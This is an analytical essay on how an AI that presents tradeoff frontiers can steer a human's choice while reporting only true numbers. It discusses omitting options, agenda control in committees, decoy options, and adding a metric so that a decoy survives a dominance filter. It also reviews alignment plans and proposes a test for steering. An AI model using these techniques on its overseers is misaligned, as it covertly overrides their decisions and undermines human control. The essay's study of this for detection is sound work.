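# How an AI That Presents Tradeoffs Can Steer the Human Who Chooses

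## What does it mean for an AI to map the tradeoffs while a human chooses?

Many decisions involve conflicting goals, so no option is best on all of them. One way to make such a decision is to split it between an AI system and a human. The AI works out which combinations of results are achievable and how much of one goal must be given up to gain more of another. This part is meant to be factual. The human then makes the value judgement about which tradeoffs are worth making and chooses a combination. Transplant policy provides a working example of this division of labour, and some plans for making advanced AI safe include parts of it.

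Letting an AI map the tradeoffs while a human chooses protects the human's authority only if the choice depends on the facts and the human's own values. But that choice may also depend on what the AI shows and how it shows it. People often choose differently from the same options when they are arranged differently, and here the AI arranges them. Working out how much of the outcome the AI can determine this way requires both definitions and evidence.

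### Dominance, the frontier and an invented example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and can adjust how strict its safety filter is. A stricter filter stops more harmful requests but also turns away more legitimate ones, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. An AI system tests many settings and reports five. The example and its numbers are invented, and will be reused to illustrate each effect.

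| Policy | Legitimate requests refused (percent) | Harmful requests answered (per 10,000) | Loss (10 × refused + answered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 160 | 170 |
| B | 2 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| E | 16 | 10 | 170 |

Lower is better on both metrics. One option dominates another if it matches or beats it on every metric and beats it on at least one. C would dominate a sixth policy that refused 5 percent and answered 50. It would also dominate one at 4 and 45, which ties with C on refusals and does worse on harm. Anyone who wants fewer refusals and fewer harmful answers can discard such policies without deciding how to weigh one against the other. The options that are not dominated form the tradeoff frontier, also called the Pareto frontier. All five policies lie on it, since each step down the table doubles the refusals and halves the harmful answers. The option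 the human selects is the operating point.

To choose an operating point on the frontier, a person needs an exchange rate between the metrics, and testing the chatbot cannot determine which rate is right. Suppose she considers one more percentage point of refused legitimate requests as bad as ten more harmful answers per 10,000. Her loss is then ten times the refusal percentage plus the number of harmful answers per 10,000, as shown in the last column, and C is best. C stays best for any rate between 5 and 20. B is best between 20 and 80, A above 80, D between 1.25 and 5, and E below 1.25.

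Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, distinguishes two ways for a computer to handle several objectives. Scalarised optimisation weights each objective, adds up the results and returns the option with the best total. Pareto optimisation returns the whole set of undominated options. Self-driving cars use the first method. At every time step, the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of terms such as safety, comfort and progress, and engineers tune the weights on test scenarios. Wang remarks that nobody claims those weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Pareto optimisation at least leaves the objectives unweighted, so a human can see that the weighing still has to be done.

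Being on the frontier is only weak evidence that an option is good, though. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, so a Pareto algorithm keeps both, although no sane person would find the choice difficult. In the table, A and C are both on the frontier, but A is more than twice as bad as C for the chooser with a rate of 10.

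### A real frontier: who gets a donated liver

A deceased donor's liver can go to a patient nearby or to a sicker one far away. Wider sharing evens out access between regions but adds transport time, cost and the risk of damage to the organ while it is cold and without blood. In a study that Wang uses as a main example, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated the national liver transplant system using historical US registry data. They tried hundreds of policy configurations drawn from seven distribution schemes. One ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

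For each configuration, the researchers recorded total deaths, variation in access between regions, transport distance, and the distribution of transplants across bands of illness severity. The frontiers they plotted showed which configurations were dominated by others, and they left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

The policymakers in this case make their value judgement about a configuration rather than an individual patient. Once they adopt it, it automatically ranks the candidates for every later organ. Choosing an operating point therefore decides many cases at once, as it also does for the company with the chatbot, so a small push during that choice affects all of those cases.

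The analysts also made several decisions before the policy community saw a chart. They chose the seven schemes, the parameters to vary within them, and the outcomes to record. A patient group that cared most about time on the waiting list, for example, would find no axis for it. This is not a criticism of the study, since any study has to set limits. But policymakers can choose only within those limits, and an AI system that does the analysts' work also sets them.

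### Why the split appeals for alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript that has not yet been peer reviewed, gives reasons to think that this research cannot be neatly separated from the choice of goals. That would complicate the idea that an AI could do most of the research, which looks like engineering, while humans supply the goals.

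One reason is that the field relies on what philosophers of science call mixed claims, meaning empirical claims with at least one variable that presupposes a value judgement. "This training method makes the model more harmless without making it less helpful" is a claim about cause and effect, but its truth depends on what counts as harmless and helpful. The column headings in the chatbot table also depend on value judgements, because somebody had to decide which requests were legitimate and which were harmful before anyone could count them. Another reason is inductive risk. When evidence is uncertain, a researcher must decide how much to require before accepting a conclusion, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. Dung thinks that wrongly judging a system to be aligned is in many cases worse than wrongly judging it to be misaligned. Companies use such verdicts when deciding which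 models to release, so mistakes can affect people outside the laboratory.

An AI that does alignment research will have to make these judgements or hand them to someone else. A standard proposal in the philosophy of science is to state results as conditionals of the form "if one accepts these values, then this follows". A frontier does this compactly. The five policies amount to a list such as "if your rate lies between 5 and 20, take C; if it lies between 20 and 80, take B", so the researcher, human or machine, never has to assert a rate.

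Dung recommends conditional reporting for value assumptions that are important and hard to settle, but notes that philosophers dispute the strategy as a general rule and that alignment researchers do not consistently follow it. None of the empirical studies Dung reviews describes an assumption as ethical or normative in its abstract. The recommendation has two limits. If values enter at every step, stating all of them as conditions makes the report too complicated to use. Deciding which alternatives to consider also requires value judgements, so some of them look inescapable. The second limit seems right, and it is where the division of labour between AI and human is weakest. An AI that reports five policies on two metrics has already judged that these policies and metrics deserve the human's attention.

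### What the alignment plans propose

Several plans for safe advanced AI separate planning from deciding. Those below come close, in different ways, to proposing that an AI display a tradeoff frontier and a human pick a point on it, though none proposes this explicitly.

Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues for "open agencies" in place of single opaque agents. Diverse AI models produce plans on request, diverse critics help select among them, and other systems carry out bounded tasks with budgets and schedules, while humans direct and revise the whole process. The proposal does not discuss frontiers or operating points, but two details are relevant here. Drexler expects that in routine operation most of the generated plans will be discarded, so a great deal of sifting happens before a person looks. The proposal also describes roles that one large model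 could in principle fill alone, alternating between proposing and criticising plans.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* presents a more detailed plan under the same name. davidad (David Dalrymple), who wrote it, has since marked it as largely outdated. In this plan, AI systems train policies that do well under various weightings of what the stakeholders want. A "bargaining solver" then computes how good each policy would be for each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal. The stakeholders receive reports on that policy and on how the world would go without it, and decide by some form of vote whether to deploy it. So the humans say what they want at the start and accept or reject a policy at the end, but software chooses the point on the Pareto frontier. AI services also help the humans say what they want. "Elicitors" translate people's wishes into a formal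 language, and an agenda-setting system helps their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are up for negotiation.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a plainer account by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, lists the questions this leaves open: who the stakeholders would be, who would speak for them, how much weight each would get, and how anyone would evaluate their gains and losses. Even an exactly Pareto-optimal bargaining solution can depend on the answers.

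The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder created by the British Parliament, backed part of the scheme through a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), reserves one strand for the social side, in which groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications before "go/no-go decisions" about each deployment. The call for proposals in that strand, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million and comes closest to describing a frontier of tradeoffs. Its open problems include frameworks for exploring the Pareto frontier by machine learning and for finding a policy on it that carries out a bargaining solution. It also asks for ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. ARIA funded several projects,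 including one by Markus Brill on using social choice theory to aggregate people's safety preferences. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a sharper focus on mathematical tooling and cybersecurity, with Dalrymple moving to an advisory role.

These plans and funding calls contain no evidence on how people choose when an AI has prepared the options. They do show that serious designers want human values to enter at a few specified points, with AI systems doing most of the work in between.

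### Where the AI makes choices of its own

Before testing the five chatbot policies, the AI had to choose metrics. It measured refusals as a share of all legitimate requests and harm as the number of harmful answers, all weighted equally. It could instead have counted only severe harms, or counted medical refusals separately. If severity were a third metric, the discarded policy at 5 and 50 might return to the frontier, provided its harmful answers were all trivial.

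The AI then searched, and the method of search leaves traces in the result. Suppose that C answered 65 harmful requests instead of 40. No other policy in the table would dominate it: B answers more harmful requests, and D refuses more legitimate ones. Yet no exchange rate would make it the best. It beats B only at rates below 7.5 and beats D only at rates above 11.25. An AI that searches by trying one weighting after another would never return this policy, although a chooser who dislikes extremes might want it. (If the company can switch at random between B and D, using B two thirds of the time, it gets 4 and 60 on average, which dominates 4 and 65. The gap matters where such mixing is impractical.)

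After the search, the AI filters the options. Removing dominated options is harmless if everybody accepts the metrics and trusts the numbers. But the AI may also remove policies because they seem infeasible, legally doubtful or too uncertain, and this requires judgements that removing dominated options does not.

The options that remain are usually still too many to show. A filter with a continuous dial has infinitely many settings, including perhaps one at 3 percent and 53 answers, but the human sees only five rows, which somebody or something selected. The AI also has to choose the order of the rows and their wording, such as "8 percent refused" or "92 percent served". It may mark one as recommended or show it first. In interactive optimisation tools, which let a user move along the frontier step by step, the starting point has the same function as the option recommended or shown first.

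An AI can make all of these choices and still get every number right. The numbers in the example's table would be correct whichever five policies the AI listed and whichever it put on top.

### Choice architecture, with an AI as the architect

Behavioural economists call this kind of work "choice architecture". In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used the term for the setting in which people choose, and called the person who arranges it a choice architect. Examples include an official who designs a form and a manager who decides which dishes to put at the front of a canteen. A nudge, in their sense, changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives.

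Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, argue that software can act as a choice architect because the work is essentially selection. An architect with an objective picks an option to favour and a technique for favouring it, such as a default or a remark about what most people do. Given a set of designs and data on how people respond, a machine can make both selections faster than a person could, and differently for each individual. Facebook's News Feed already did something similar a decade ago, when it showed a user around 300 of some 1,500 posts a day. Mills and Sætra hold that the people who build and run such a system remain responsible for it, even when none of them can explain why a particular user saw a particular set of options.

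Mills and Sætra note that choice architects, as traditionally understood, cannot expand or reduce the set of options. An AI that maps a frontier has more room to steer because it determines which options are in the set. A Facebook user can visit a friend's page that the feed has skipped, but a policymaker who is shown five policies has nowhere to look up a sixth that only the AI has computed. The management writers Michael Schrage and David Kiron use the phrase "intelligent choice architectures" for AI systems that generate and refine options as well as present them, and recommend such systems to companies as a way to make better decisions. They may well be right, but when a system is useful because it finds options the human would not have thought of, the human cannot tell which ones it has left out.

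An AI that maps tradeoffs may influence a human's choice without having any objective for it, unlike the autonomous architect that Mills and Sætra describe, which always has an objective for people's behavior. For example, the AI may sort a table by its first column for no reason, and the order may still affect which option the human selects.

### A test for steering

Steering is a predictable shift in the human's choice, intended or not, that comes from the option set or its presentation rather than from new relevant information. Presentation is how the options appear, including their order, wording, default, metrics, scales and stated uncertainty. For example, an AI that changes the chooser's mind by reporting a new test result has informed her, but it may steer her by moving a result she already has to the top of the page.

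We can tell the two apart by checking whether the person makes the same choice under presentations that they, on reflection, call equivalent. The economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein formalized this idea in 2008. In their model, a choice depends on the set of options S and a frame f, meaning features of the situation that are irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but may affect the choice anyway. The option the person picks is written c(S, f). If c(S, f) differs from c(S, g) for two frames f and g, the frame made the difference. The set of all options that the person would pick from S under at least one frame is a measure of the presenter's latitude. If the chatbot company's chooser picks B, C or D depending on the layout but never A or E, then whoever controls the layout can determine which of B, C and D is chosen but cannot bring about A or E.

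In a 2009 article, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel drew a conclusion about welfare from the same kind of data. On their approach, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if, under all the conditions that count, she never picks the second when the first is available. In the example, C is better for her than A and E, but the data don't determine the order of B, C and D. Their method also lets an analyst exclude choices that the person made while misreading the information. This matters here because a choice she made by misreading a confusing chart shouldn't count as evidence of what is better for her.

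The chooser should decide whether two presentations are equivalent, because leaving that to the AI or its developer would defeat the purpose. The simplest procedure is to show her both versions afterwards and ask whether the difference between them is a reason to choose differently. She will presumably say no if the versions are "8 percent refused" and "92 percent served." She may reasonably follow a star next to policy D if the AI put it there because it has evidence that D works better in practice, but if the AI placed the star at random, she will probably say it should have made no difference.

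The test is hard to run because nobody can consider the same five policies twice with a fresh mind. Experimenters instead randomly assign people to different versions and compare how often each policy is chosen. This comparison can miss steering, because the totals stay the same if one layout moves some people from B to C and equally many from C to B. Some people will also change their answer when they see the same version twice, and an accurate comparison subtracts that noise.

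One objection is that no presentation is neutral, since something has to come first in a list and every number needs a unit. If every presentation influences the choice, anyone who complains that an AI "steered" the chooser seems to assume an unsteered choice that never existed. A further objection is that the chooser may have no settled preference for the presentation to distort, which Wang's view of hard choices supports. Suppose she finds neither B nor D better. If the two were exactly equal for her, a slight improvement in B, from 80 harmful answers to 75, should make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, B and D are not equal for her but what philosophers call incommensurable. Wang argues that people resolve such cases by deliberating, and that they form a preference this way without learning any new fact. If the layout of the table influences that deliberation, it helps form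 her preference.

The test still works if most of this is true. It compares two presentations with each other, so neither has to be neutral. Nor does it claim that the chooser made a mistake. When she picks B under one layout and D under another, both picks may be permissible by her own lights, but the layout determined which one she made. If an AI chose the layout, then the AI determined her pick, even though the division of labour left that choice to her. This is more pressing when preferences are unformed, because a person with no settled view of B and D is the most easily swayed. Wang observes that an arbitrary pick is fine between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday but seems out of place in a grave choice. A pick that depends on how the options happened to be sorted is also arbitrary, and the chooser doesn't know that it is.

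The objection does show that the test cannot identify which selection is truly hers. The test also cannot detect the influence of anything all the tested versions share. If every layout uses the same two metrics, her selection can stay the same across layouts even while the choice of metrics steers it. Testing for omission requires a different comparison. If she would have chosen C, a table without C is not equivalent to one with it, so the benchmark has to be her selection from the fuller set.

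## How much can an AI decide by leaving options out?

Suppose the chatbot company's AI tests all five policies but shows only A, D and E. The chooser with a rate of 10 calculates losses of 170, 100 and 170, so she picks D. She would have picked C, with a loss of 80, if she had seen the full table. Every number she saw was true, and she correctly chose the best of the three policies. Many techniques of choice architecture rely on inattention or habit, so a careful enough person could resist them, but omission works just as well on a perfectly rational chooser.

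The AI doesn't need to know her exact rate either. In the full table D is best only for rates between 1.25 and 5. Among A, D and E it is best for every rate between 1.25 and 20, so the omission moves everyone who would have chosen C. (It also sends the people who would have chosen B to A, which an AI that favours strict filters would not want.)

Requiring the AI to show a minimum number of options limits the damage. Any three of the five policies include B, C or D, so if the AI must show at least three, this chooser never ends up with A or E and her loss never exceeds 100. This protection weakens as the frontier grows, because even a list of fifty options may then contain nothing close to her best one.

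A rational chooser might also wonder why the table jumps from 1 percent refused to 8 percent. If she knows that the filter has a dial, she can infer that there are settings in between. But to infer this she needs some idea of what is possible, and she is relying on the AI to tell her. And with five metrics, no single column is likely to show an obvious gap.

### One proposal and a fallback

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled the extreme case, in which the people choosing can only accept or reject a single proposal. In their model of local public spending, a school board or public works department proposes a budget. If residents vote it down, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter and assume that it knows the voters'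 preferences and wants to spend as much as possible. It therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback. The setter need not be selfish, since a school superintendent, for example, may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

Now suppose A is the chatbot's current policy and the AI proposes only D as a replacement. The chooser compares D's loss of 100 with A's 170 and accepts D, although C would have been better.

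The AI could push her further if the dial were continuous. Suppose that a setting which refuses x percent of legitimate requests answers 160/x harmful ones, as all five rows of the table do. Her loss is then 10x + 160/x. This is 170 at the fallback, A, where x = 1, and 170 again at x = 16, so she prefers any setting between 1 and 16 to the fallback. If the AI proposes 15.9 percent, she accepts, even though her loss falls only to about 169 and the best setting would reduce it to 80. Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters say yes, and under that assumption she would accept even E.

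The AI has less of this power when the fallback is better for her. If the company already runs B, at x = 2, the strictest setting she will accept is 8 percent. If the fallback is 3 percent, the strictest is about 5.3 percent, and if it is C, she rejects every change. Romer and Rosenthal prove a similar result for majority votes on a single budget. If the fallback is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it can raise the budget that passes but cannot reduce it. Once the fallback reaches that ideal, no larger budget can pass.

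They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. Under standard cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its right size doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that every one of them would have liked to be cheaper. Oddly, most voters can be better off when the setter may levy some tax without asking them, because it can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

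Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of these theoretical results. In Oregon, a school district's fallback budget depended on its tax base in 1916, so fallbacks varied widely for reasons that later boards could not control. The model predicts higher spending where the fallback is low, whereas the fallback should make no difference if competing proposals settled the budget.

When an AI adviser presents options, the fallback is whatever happens if the human rejects them all. A company that must launch on Monday and has no working filter will accept almost any filter, but it could refuse the AI's options if it already had a tolerable policy in place.

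The setter's power also depends on what Romer and Rosenthal call "barriers to entry" for alternatives. If the chooser may ask what is available between 1 and 8 percent, the AI has to show her B or C or give a false answer. The right to ask is stronger than the right to reject a proposal and wait for another, because after a rejection the setter still controls what comes next. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979) goes on to consider setters who exploit a sequence of elections. The 1978 paper leaves open how much power the setter would keep if others competed for its role. The same question matters if a second AI system may propose its own options.

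### When a committee chooses

The AI must leave out an option to change the result when one person with consistent preferences is choosing, but if a committee chooses by majority vote, the AI may be able to change the result just by setting the order of the votes.

This cannot happen in the chatbot example if the members differ only in their exchange rates. Each member then has a favourite policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it in either direction, so the median member's favourite wins every head-to-head vote. But with a third metric, the frontier is usually a surface rather than a line, and majorities can prefer policy A to B, B to C, and C to A.

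A three-member committee is choosing among four policies, P, Q, R and S, and S is slightly worse than P on every metric. From best to worst, the first member ranks them P, S, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, S, and the third R, P, S, Q. The committee starts with P. The AI proposes R, which beats P by two votes to one. It then proposes Q, which beats R two to one, and finally S, which beats Q two to one. The committee has moved from P to S by majority vote, although all three members prefer P to S.

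McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that this problem is general. When options vary along two or more dimensions, there is almost never one that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. When there is none, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. An agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences can therefore lead a committee to almost any outcome, provided that members vote for the option they prefer in each pair. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider class of preferences and pointed out that the series can end at a dominated option, as it does at S.

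*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains how much this depends on the procedure. If the members see the whole agenda in advance and know one another's preferences, they can vote strategically. A 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast shows that the AI then cannot get S adopted, because P beats both S and everything that S beats. If the existing policy, P, must enter the final vote, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires, the winner has to beat P. Only R can do that, so the AI is back to making one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

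How far the setter wants to move the committee also matters. Feld and his coauthors use a measure called the yolk. In two dimensions, a median line is one with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every such line. If the yolk is small, the committee has something close to an agreed centre, and a setter needs a long and elaborate agenda to move it far from that centre. Feld and his coauthors conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

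That makes McKelvey's theorem a poor forecast of what most committees will do. But an AI tool that shows a committee one new option at a time and asks whether it is better than the current favourite is using the procedure that helps an agenda setter most. The members cannot see which options will come later, so they have little choice but to vote for what they prefer now.

### Why an AI cannot show everything

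Leaving options out is often unavoidable, because frontiers grow quickly with the number of metrics. Suppose an AI tests n policies whose scores on m metrics are random and independent, without ties. Consider the policy that does worst on the last metric. It dominates no other policy, and it is on the frontier only if no other policy beats it on all of the remaining m − 1 metrics. The chance of that is the expected size of a frontier with m − 1 metrics, divided by n. If F(n, m) is the expected number of undominated policies, then

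F(n, m) = F(n − 1, m) + F(n, m − 1)/n, with F(n, 1) = 1.

For two metrics this adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For very large n, F(n, m) approaches (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, which is easy to compute but too low for a realistic number of policies. With 1,000 policies the figures are:

| Metrics | Approximation | Exact expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 29 |
| 4 | 55 | 76 |
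| 5 | 95 | 157 |

Real metrics are rarely independent. The frontier shrinks if policies that do well on one metric tend to do well on the others, and it grows if the metrics conflict. Metrics usually conflict when there is a tradeoff to map. *Skyline Queries, Front and Back*, by Chomicki, Ciaccia and Meneghetti, reviews how databases compute frontiers, which database researchers call skylines. It reports that both analysis and experiments have found impractically large skylines.

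There is also no frontier option that an AI can safely drop for every possible chooser. Chomicki and colleagues prove that each frontier option is the single best under some scoring rule that never penalises an improvement. For any given frontier option, their rule scores every option by the metric on which it compares worst with that one. Every rival is worse on at least one metric, so every rival gets a lower score. This would apply even to C if it answered 65 harmful requests instead of 40, although no fixed exchange rate between metrics would then select it.

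An AI that knows something about the chooser's values can do better. If her rate is certain to be between 5 and 20, she needs only row C. So the options an AI can leave out without harm depend on what the human wants, and she often hasn't decided that when the AI draws up the list.

### Do people choose better from a short list?

A common reason for showing few options is that too many make people choose badly or not at all, which psychologists call choice overload. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a grocery shop with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Thirty percent of the customers who saw the small display bought a jam, compared with 3 percent of those who saw the large one.

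Later experiments did not reliably find the same effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. One of those experiments repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload. Results varied a lot between experiments. People with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options. Published papers were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished ones.

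Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found more support for choice overload. Overload was greater when the decision task was difficult, the options were complex, people were unsure of their preferences, or they mainly wanted to save effort. The overall effect of having more options was significant once the analysis accounted for these four factors.

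The two analyses can both be right, since an average effect near zero may combine harm in some conditions with benefit in others. Someone choosing an operating point probably faces several of the harmful conditions. The options are complex, and she may never have decided how much refusals matter to her. Scheibehenne and colleagues also say that overload occurs only when no option is obviously dominant, though this alone isn't enough to cause it. A frontier meets this condition because, by definition, none of its options dominates another.

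Still, this is weak support for a very short list. In the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues combined, the small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34, so they offer little reason to cut a table from seven rows to three. Most of the studies measured how satisfied people were or whether they chose anything, which doesn't show whether they missed the option that best fitted their values. A chooser who sees only A, D and E may be entirely satisfied with D even if an omitted option would have suited her better.

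### How software thins a frontier

*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys the tools that help people choose after an optimiser has produced a frontier. It notes that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, and that there is no standard procedure for narrowing them to one. Its main example is the Nile, where Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia need a plan for releasing water from four reservoirs. The objectives include reducing water shortages downstream and generating hydropower, and each solution is a schedule of monthly releases over twenty years.

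Some tools try to show every solution. A parallel coordinates plot, for example, gives each objective a vertical axis and draws each solution as a line across all of them. The plot becomes cluttered when there are many solutions, so a tool may highlight the best one for each objective. Osika and colleagues warn that these extremes may not be the most suitable choices. In the chatbot table, the extremes would be A and E, the two worst options for a chooser with a rate of 10.

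Other tools look for patterns in the solutions. Decision trees can find simple rules that separate preferred solutions from undesirable ones, and clustering groups similar solutions so that a person can look at one from each group. Clustering can remove the best option, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose a tool must represent the five chatbot policies by three, and picks the three that minimise the total distance from each policy to its nearest representative. On the raw numbers, the harm column dominates the distances because its values are larger, so the tool groups C, D and E and shows A, B and D. If it first rescales both metrics to the same range, it groups B, C and D and shows A, C and E. Whether the chooser is shown C therefore depends on a technical setting that she never sees.

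Software can also group solutions by what people would do rather than by the results. On the Nile, two release schedules with similar totals for water and power might leave different months dry. Grouping solutions well by action may group them poorly by outcome, so Osika and colleagues describe a method that looks for groups whose solutions are similar in both.

The timing of the human's input also matters. She can state her preferences before the optimiser runs, after she has seen its results, or along the way. Stating them first allows the shortest list, but Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while choosing. An interactive tool lets her look at a few policies, say that 8 percent refused is too many, and see more options below that figure. She can then ask for more options, which voters facing a monopoly agenda setter cannot do.

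### Hidden, never found or ruled out

If the company logs every policy the AI tested, other people can identify options that the AI found but did not show. They can add C back to the table and see whether the chooser changes her mind, or measure how well the shown set covers the logged frontier. Anyone who has the log and knows her rate can calculate that leaving out C increased her loss by 20 points.

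No log contains an option that the AI never searched for. The search can also discard good options through the way it summarises results. Osika and colleagues point out that a frontier computed from average outcomes may be incomplete for people who care about individual outcomes. Suppose policy C answers 40 harmful requests per 10,000 on average but 200 in an occasional bad month, while another policy with the same refusals answers 42 every month. C dominates on averages, so the search drops the steadier policy, although a company that fears bad months would want it. Only a new search with different methods or metrics would reveal the missing options.

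Sometimes the AI rules out an option with a constraint the human did not set. It might assume that no acceptable policy answers more than 30 harmful requests per 10,000, and so present only D and E as "feasible". The limit may be sensible or even legally required. But if the AI came up with it, it is a value judgement presented as a technical condition, because it rules out a policy with 31 harmful answers however few legitimate requests that policy refuses. The human can easily correct this if the AI lists its constraints beside the table and lets the human remove them.

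The order in which an AI applies constraints and removes dominated options can also matter. Chomicki and colleagues show that either order gives the same result if any option that dominates an allowed one is also allowed. A cap on harmful answers meets this condition, but many legal and practical constraints don't. Suppose the AI first discards the policy with 4 percent refused and 45 harmful answers, because C dominates it. The company's lawyers then reject C because it stores users' messages. The discarded policy would now be the chooser's best option, with a loss of 85, but the best options in her table are B and D, with a loss of 100 each. To avoid this, the AI has to apply such constraints before removing dominated options, or go back to the full list whenever somebody rules an option out.

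## Can an added option change the choice between the others?

Rules against omission push an AI to show more options, but an AI can also steer people by adding one. In many experiments, adding an option that almost nobody picked changed how people chose among the others.

Suppose the AI shows the chooser only B, which refuses 2 percent of legitimate requests and answers 80 harmful ones, and D, which refuses 8 percent and answers 20. At her rate of 10, both have a loss of 100, so she has no reason to prefer either. The AI now adds a policy D* that refuses 9 percent and answers 25. D beats D* on both metrics, while B beats it only on refusals. D* has a loss of 115, so she won't choose it, but its presence may make her more likely to choose D. Researchers in marketing and psychology call an option like D* a decoy, and its influence the decoy effect or attraction effect. If the AI wanted her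 to choose B, it could instead add a policy slightly worse than B on both metrics, such as one that refuses 3 percent and answers 85.

### The first decoy experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. The students knew two numbers about each product. For example, one beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The first beer dominates this decoy because it has a higher rating at the same price, but the second does not because it is more expensive. The product that dominated the decoy gained an average of 9.2 percentage points in share when the decoy was added, though students chose the decoy only 2 percent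 of the time.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target, the product the decoy was meant to help, got 53 percent of their choices without the decoy and 56 percent with it. Huber and colleagues think this difference was small because many students repeated their earlier answers.

The gain depended on how the decoy compared with the target. It was 13 points when the decoy matched the target on its strong attribute and was worse on its weak one, and 8 points when the decoy was worse on both. When the decoy was worse only on the strong attribute, the gain was 4 points and not statistically significant. D* is worse than D on both metrics, so on these figures an AI trying to promote D would do better with a decoy at 12 percent refused and 20 answered.

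One explanation is that such a decoy makes the target's weakness look smaller. D's refusal rate is 6 percentage points higher than B's, which may seem less serious if the refusals column runs from 2 to 12 instead of from 2 to 8. If so, a more extreme decoy should work better, but Huber and colleagues found that it did not.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide between two options look for a reason they could defend. "D beats D* on everything" is such a reason, and it holds however anyone weighs refusals against harm. Simonson told some of 372 students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification, and promised the others confidentiality. A $1.90 beer won 31 percent of choices when there was no decoy, 43 percent when it dominated the decoy, and 19 percent when its rival did. So whoever placed the decoy could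 move the beer's share by 24 points. The swing was 16 points among students who expected confidentiality and 33 among those who expected to justify themselves. A decoy would probably have a larger effect at the chatbot company too, because people who choose a safety policy usually have to explain it to a board or a regulator.

### Which rules of rational choice the decoy breaks

Huber and colleagues set out to test a condition called regularity, which says that adding options to a set cannot raise the probability of choosing an option that was already in it. If S is a subset of T and x belongs to S, then

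Pr(x; S) ≥ Pr(x; T).

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stronger condition than regularity. It requires that the preference between two options not depend on which others are available. In the probabilistic version that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, the ratio between the two options' shares stays constant. Suppose half of a large group chooses B and half chooses D, and then D* is added and attracts 2 percent. Luce's model predicts 49 percent each for B and D, while regularity allows any result in which neither exceeds 50 percent. If D rises to 59 percent, roughly what the 1982 average implies, both conditions fail.

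Independence often fails for ordinary reasons. If the AI adds a policy nearly identical to D and just as good, D's supporters will split between the two while B's supporters stay with B, so the ratio of B to D will rise. This doesn't violate regularity, and in 1977 Luce wrote that no experiment had contradicted that condition. The decoy effect was striking because it violated regularity, which is weaker than independence, and did so in a predictable direction. Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects. One violates regularity, and the other violates a related condition, the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference.

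### Getting a decoy past a dominance filter

An AI that shows only frontier options has to remove D*, because D dominates it. But dominance depends on the list of metrics, which the AI may also control. For example, it could add a column for the average delay before the chatbot replies.

| Policy | Legitimate requests refused (percent) | Harmful requests answered (per 10,000) | Average delay (seconds) |
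|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 80 | 1.3 |
| D | 8 | 20 | 1.3 |
| D* | 9 | 25 | 1.2 |

D no longer dominates D*, so D* belongs on the frontier and the filter keeps it. All the numbers are true. The chooser would prefer D* to D only if a tenth of a second mattered more to them than 15 points of loss, so D* is still an option that hardly anyone wants.

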